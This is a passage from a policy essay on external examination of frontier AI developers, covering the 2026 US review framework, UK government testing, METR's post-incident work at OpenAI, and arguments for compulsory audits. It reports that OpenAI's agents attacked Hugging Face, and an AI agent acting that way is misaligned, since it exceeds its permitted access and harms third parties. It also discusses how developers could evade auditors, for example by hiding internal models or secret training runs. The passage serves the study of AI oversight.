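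**Timing.** Suppose an examiner needs 20 working days to test a model but receives it five working days before launch. The examiner can run only a quarter of the tests, and acting on a serious finding from the last day would mean cancelling an announced launch. A late examination can still inform the public, but the developer's schedule has made the findings much harder to act on.

An examiner can report accurately on one model and still miss the company's main danger. A developer may have internal research models, versions for particular customers and tools with wider permissions than its public product. It can invite outsiders to test the public product, which is probably the one it has prepared most carefully. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a company may secure the service its customers use but poorly protect the computers that store its model weights. A thief who steals the weights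 can run the model without the company's filters.

Findings can also go out of date, for example if a developer connects a tested model to a new tool or relaxes a filter. The report would still be accurate for the old configuration, but customers could easily mistake it for a report on the new one.

The scope of an examination also includes how much of a model's behaviour the examiner sees. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), gave the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking. Examiners need a record of every step, and the developer decides whether to provide one.

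Readers can learn little from a favourable report if the developer chooses which reports to publish, even when every examiner is honest. Suppose half of new models are dangerous, an examiner detects 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, and safe models always pass. If a developer hires one examiner and publishes only favourable reports, a model with a published report still has a 29 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the developer privately hires three independent examiners and publishes one favourable report, a dangerous model has three chances to pass, and the figure rises to 44 per cent, close to the 50 per cent chance before any examination.

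Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, which would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of checking only what the company selected. If a company withheld something without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about it, as financial auditors sometimes do. A developer would have to accept these rules before it knew what the auditor would find, and it has little reason to do so while it can get credit for much weaker audits.

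A developer could also end the arrangement. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic and OpenAI can drop the evaluations by the outside firms they promote. If the evaluators had already published something, critics would at least notice that they were gone.

### The American order

The White House order of June 2026 asked federal agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Developers could ask the government whether a model under development counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, they could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cybersecurity abilities.

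The access therefore comes earlier than a test just before public release, but the order covers only what a model could do in a cyberattack and who should get the model early to strengthen their defences. It does not direct the agencies to examine a developer's safety records or interview its staff. The 30-day limit is also much shorter than a level 2 audit, which takes several months, though government specialists with classified information may learn things in 30 days that private auditors could not learn in a year.

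The results are mostly secret. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and confidentiality terms protect the developer's information. The framework met its 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration would not say who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

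Secrecy may also affect developers unequally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that the administration had largely left open-source developers out of its preview. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for them, whereas a small one may not know that its model is covered until late in development. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but that does not justify keeping secret the length of the review or the rights of the companies under review.

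At least one developer changed a launch that summer. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI did so under pressure from the Trump administration. Earlier that month, the government had also restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described that measure as a ban on use by foreigners, while the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as the administration revoking public access.

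Both interventions came weeks before the framework was ready, so they are weak evidence that voluntary examination works and better evidence that the government can influence a launch without a licensing law. The public also cannot tell whether a test result, a political judgement or something else decided the outcome in either case.

Critics with different politics concluded that the programme was not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation called it a de facto system of involuntary preapproval, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the framework voluntary "in name only". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules. If these critics are right, the order reaches unwilling developers, but through pressure with no written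 limits. A developer would then have reason to cooperate with officials even if the officials' tests were poor.

The Associated Press reported in November that the Commerce Department's testing centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics feared the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others thought the connection might bring the centre more money and influence. Either could happen, but outsiders could tell which much more easily if the centre still published its results.

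### Government testers in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release with the developers' consent. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which gets $10 million a year. Its tests, such as those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, give outsiders a way to check developers' claims.

Some evidence suggests that the testing changes what developers do. Brundage and colleagues write that testing by the British institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in showing that evaluation is useful. But the claim is plausible, because developers have their own reasons to fix a known fault, especially if the repair is cheap.

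Voluntary pre-release testing has produced good examples of developers repairing faults, but repairing a fault is a smaller concession than cancelling a launch. If testers find a request that gets past a safety filter, the developer can often improve the filter and still release the model on schedule. Such repairs do not show what a developer would do about a fault that would take six months to fix while a rival was about to release a similar model.

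Access for foreign testers may also depend on the American government. Conner asked whether the unpublished framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, a developer that wanted British testers might have to turn them away.

Better technology could make developers more willing to let testers in. Anthropic and the British institute have tried a system that lets testers run their tests without seeing the developer's secrets, and without the developer seeing the test questions and preparing for them. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had so far used only small systems that were not in commercial use. If the method works on larger models, developers will find it harder to cite trade secrets as a reason to refuse testing.

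### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In August 2026, METR investigated an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI gave METR access to its models, and METR published its own account of what the agents had done. After an incident like this, investigators can examine how the failure developed, which testers can only guess at before release.

METR's investigation came too late to prevent the attack, and it is hard to tell whether it changed any particular decision. OpenAI had to respond to a public failure whatever METR concluded, so the changes it made that autumn could have been prompted by the attack itself, its own staff or outside pressure. The strongest sign that the investigation mattered is that OpenAI invited METR back in November, this time during training, when a finding could still affect the model.

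Like the other evaluators OpenAI chose, METR has some reason to stay on good terms with the company. Its willingness to publish bad news is evidence that OpenAI didn't choose it simply for being friendly. But a system that relies on one evaluator's honesty could fail when a developer picks a different one.

The three arrangements offered different combinations of access and publicity.

| | US order | UK institute | METR at OpenAI |
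|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Covered models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Models before release, by agreement with the developer | OpenAI's models, after the attack |
| Who can publish | The government decides what to share, within confidentiality terms | The institute, though developers can influence what appears | METR published its own account |
| Known effect on decisions | Government pressure limited a launch, before the framework existed | Developers fixed problems before release | None that can be separated from the effect of the attack |

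### Making an unwilling developer open its doors

Opponents of forced access argue that it encourages companies to hide things. A developer that volunteers for an examination may show the examiner a problem nobody asked about, while one forced into it answers only the questions it has to. Its managers could discuss risky decisions by phone instead of in writing, or leave an internal model off the list they give the auditor. Staff may also put in less effort, as most of the agents did in Kosfeld and Falk's laboratory experiment when someone imposed a minimum on them.

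A developer might even run fewer tests of its own. If an examiner can demand every internal result and pass it to a court, a cautious lawyer could advise the company not to look for certain dangers, so that there are no results to hand over. This is probably the most serious form of the objection, because the public would lose information that the company used to collect.

The opposing argument is that companies often do harm through ignorance. Potoski and Prakash distinguish companies that break the rules deliberately from those that don't understand them, and an examiner can help the second kind simply by pointing out a fault. A developer that dislikes oversight still doesn't want its agents to break into another company, and it may resent an examiner but later be glad to know about a hole in its security.

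On the whole, the studies support forced access. Injuries fell after California's inspectors visited employers uninvited. In Gujarat, factories that lost the right to choose their auditors polluted less. The worst concealment in that experiment happened under the old rules, which gave factories the most control over their auditors. This does not fit well with the idea that companies become honest when they can choose an examiner they trust.

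Short and Toffel's study also found that American factories kept their promises more often under close surveillance, but less often if they had made them under threat. Forcing a developer to make a promise may therefore be much less useful than forcing it to let somebody check whether it keeps one.

Even so, a factory is easier to examine than an AI company. An engineer can measure what comes out of a chimney, and an injured worker can file a claim that the employer does not control. A secret AI model emits nothing comparable for outsiders to measure, and the developer's employees may be the only people who know it exists. The studies mostly show what happens when examiners can find the harm they are looking for.

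AI examiners could measure a developer's activity more directly by counting how much its computing hardware is used, somewhat as inspectors measure emissions at a chimney. Suppose a developer has 100,000 AI chips, which can run for a total of 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the chips were busy the whole time and the developer's records explain only 65 million chip-hours, 7 million are unaccounted for. If training a dangerous model takes about 5 million, the company could have trained one in secret. Brundage and colleagues say that such accounting is technically difficult, so in audits at the lower levels, auditors will probably have to trust the company's figures.

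A bill that two members of the House introduced on 10 November 2026 would make examination compulsory without solving this problem. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models, and to information about their training and safety tests, for 30 days before release, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. This would give the agency real power over models developers want to sell, but much less over those they don't release.
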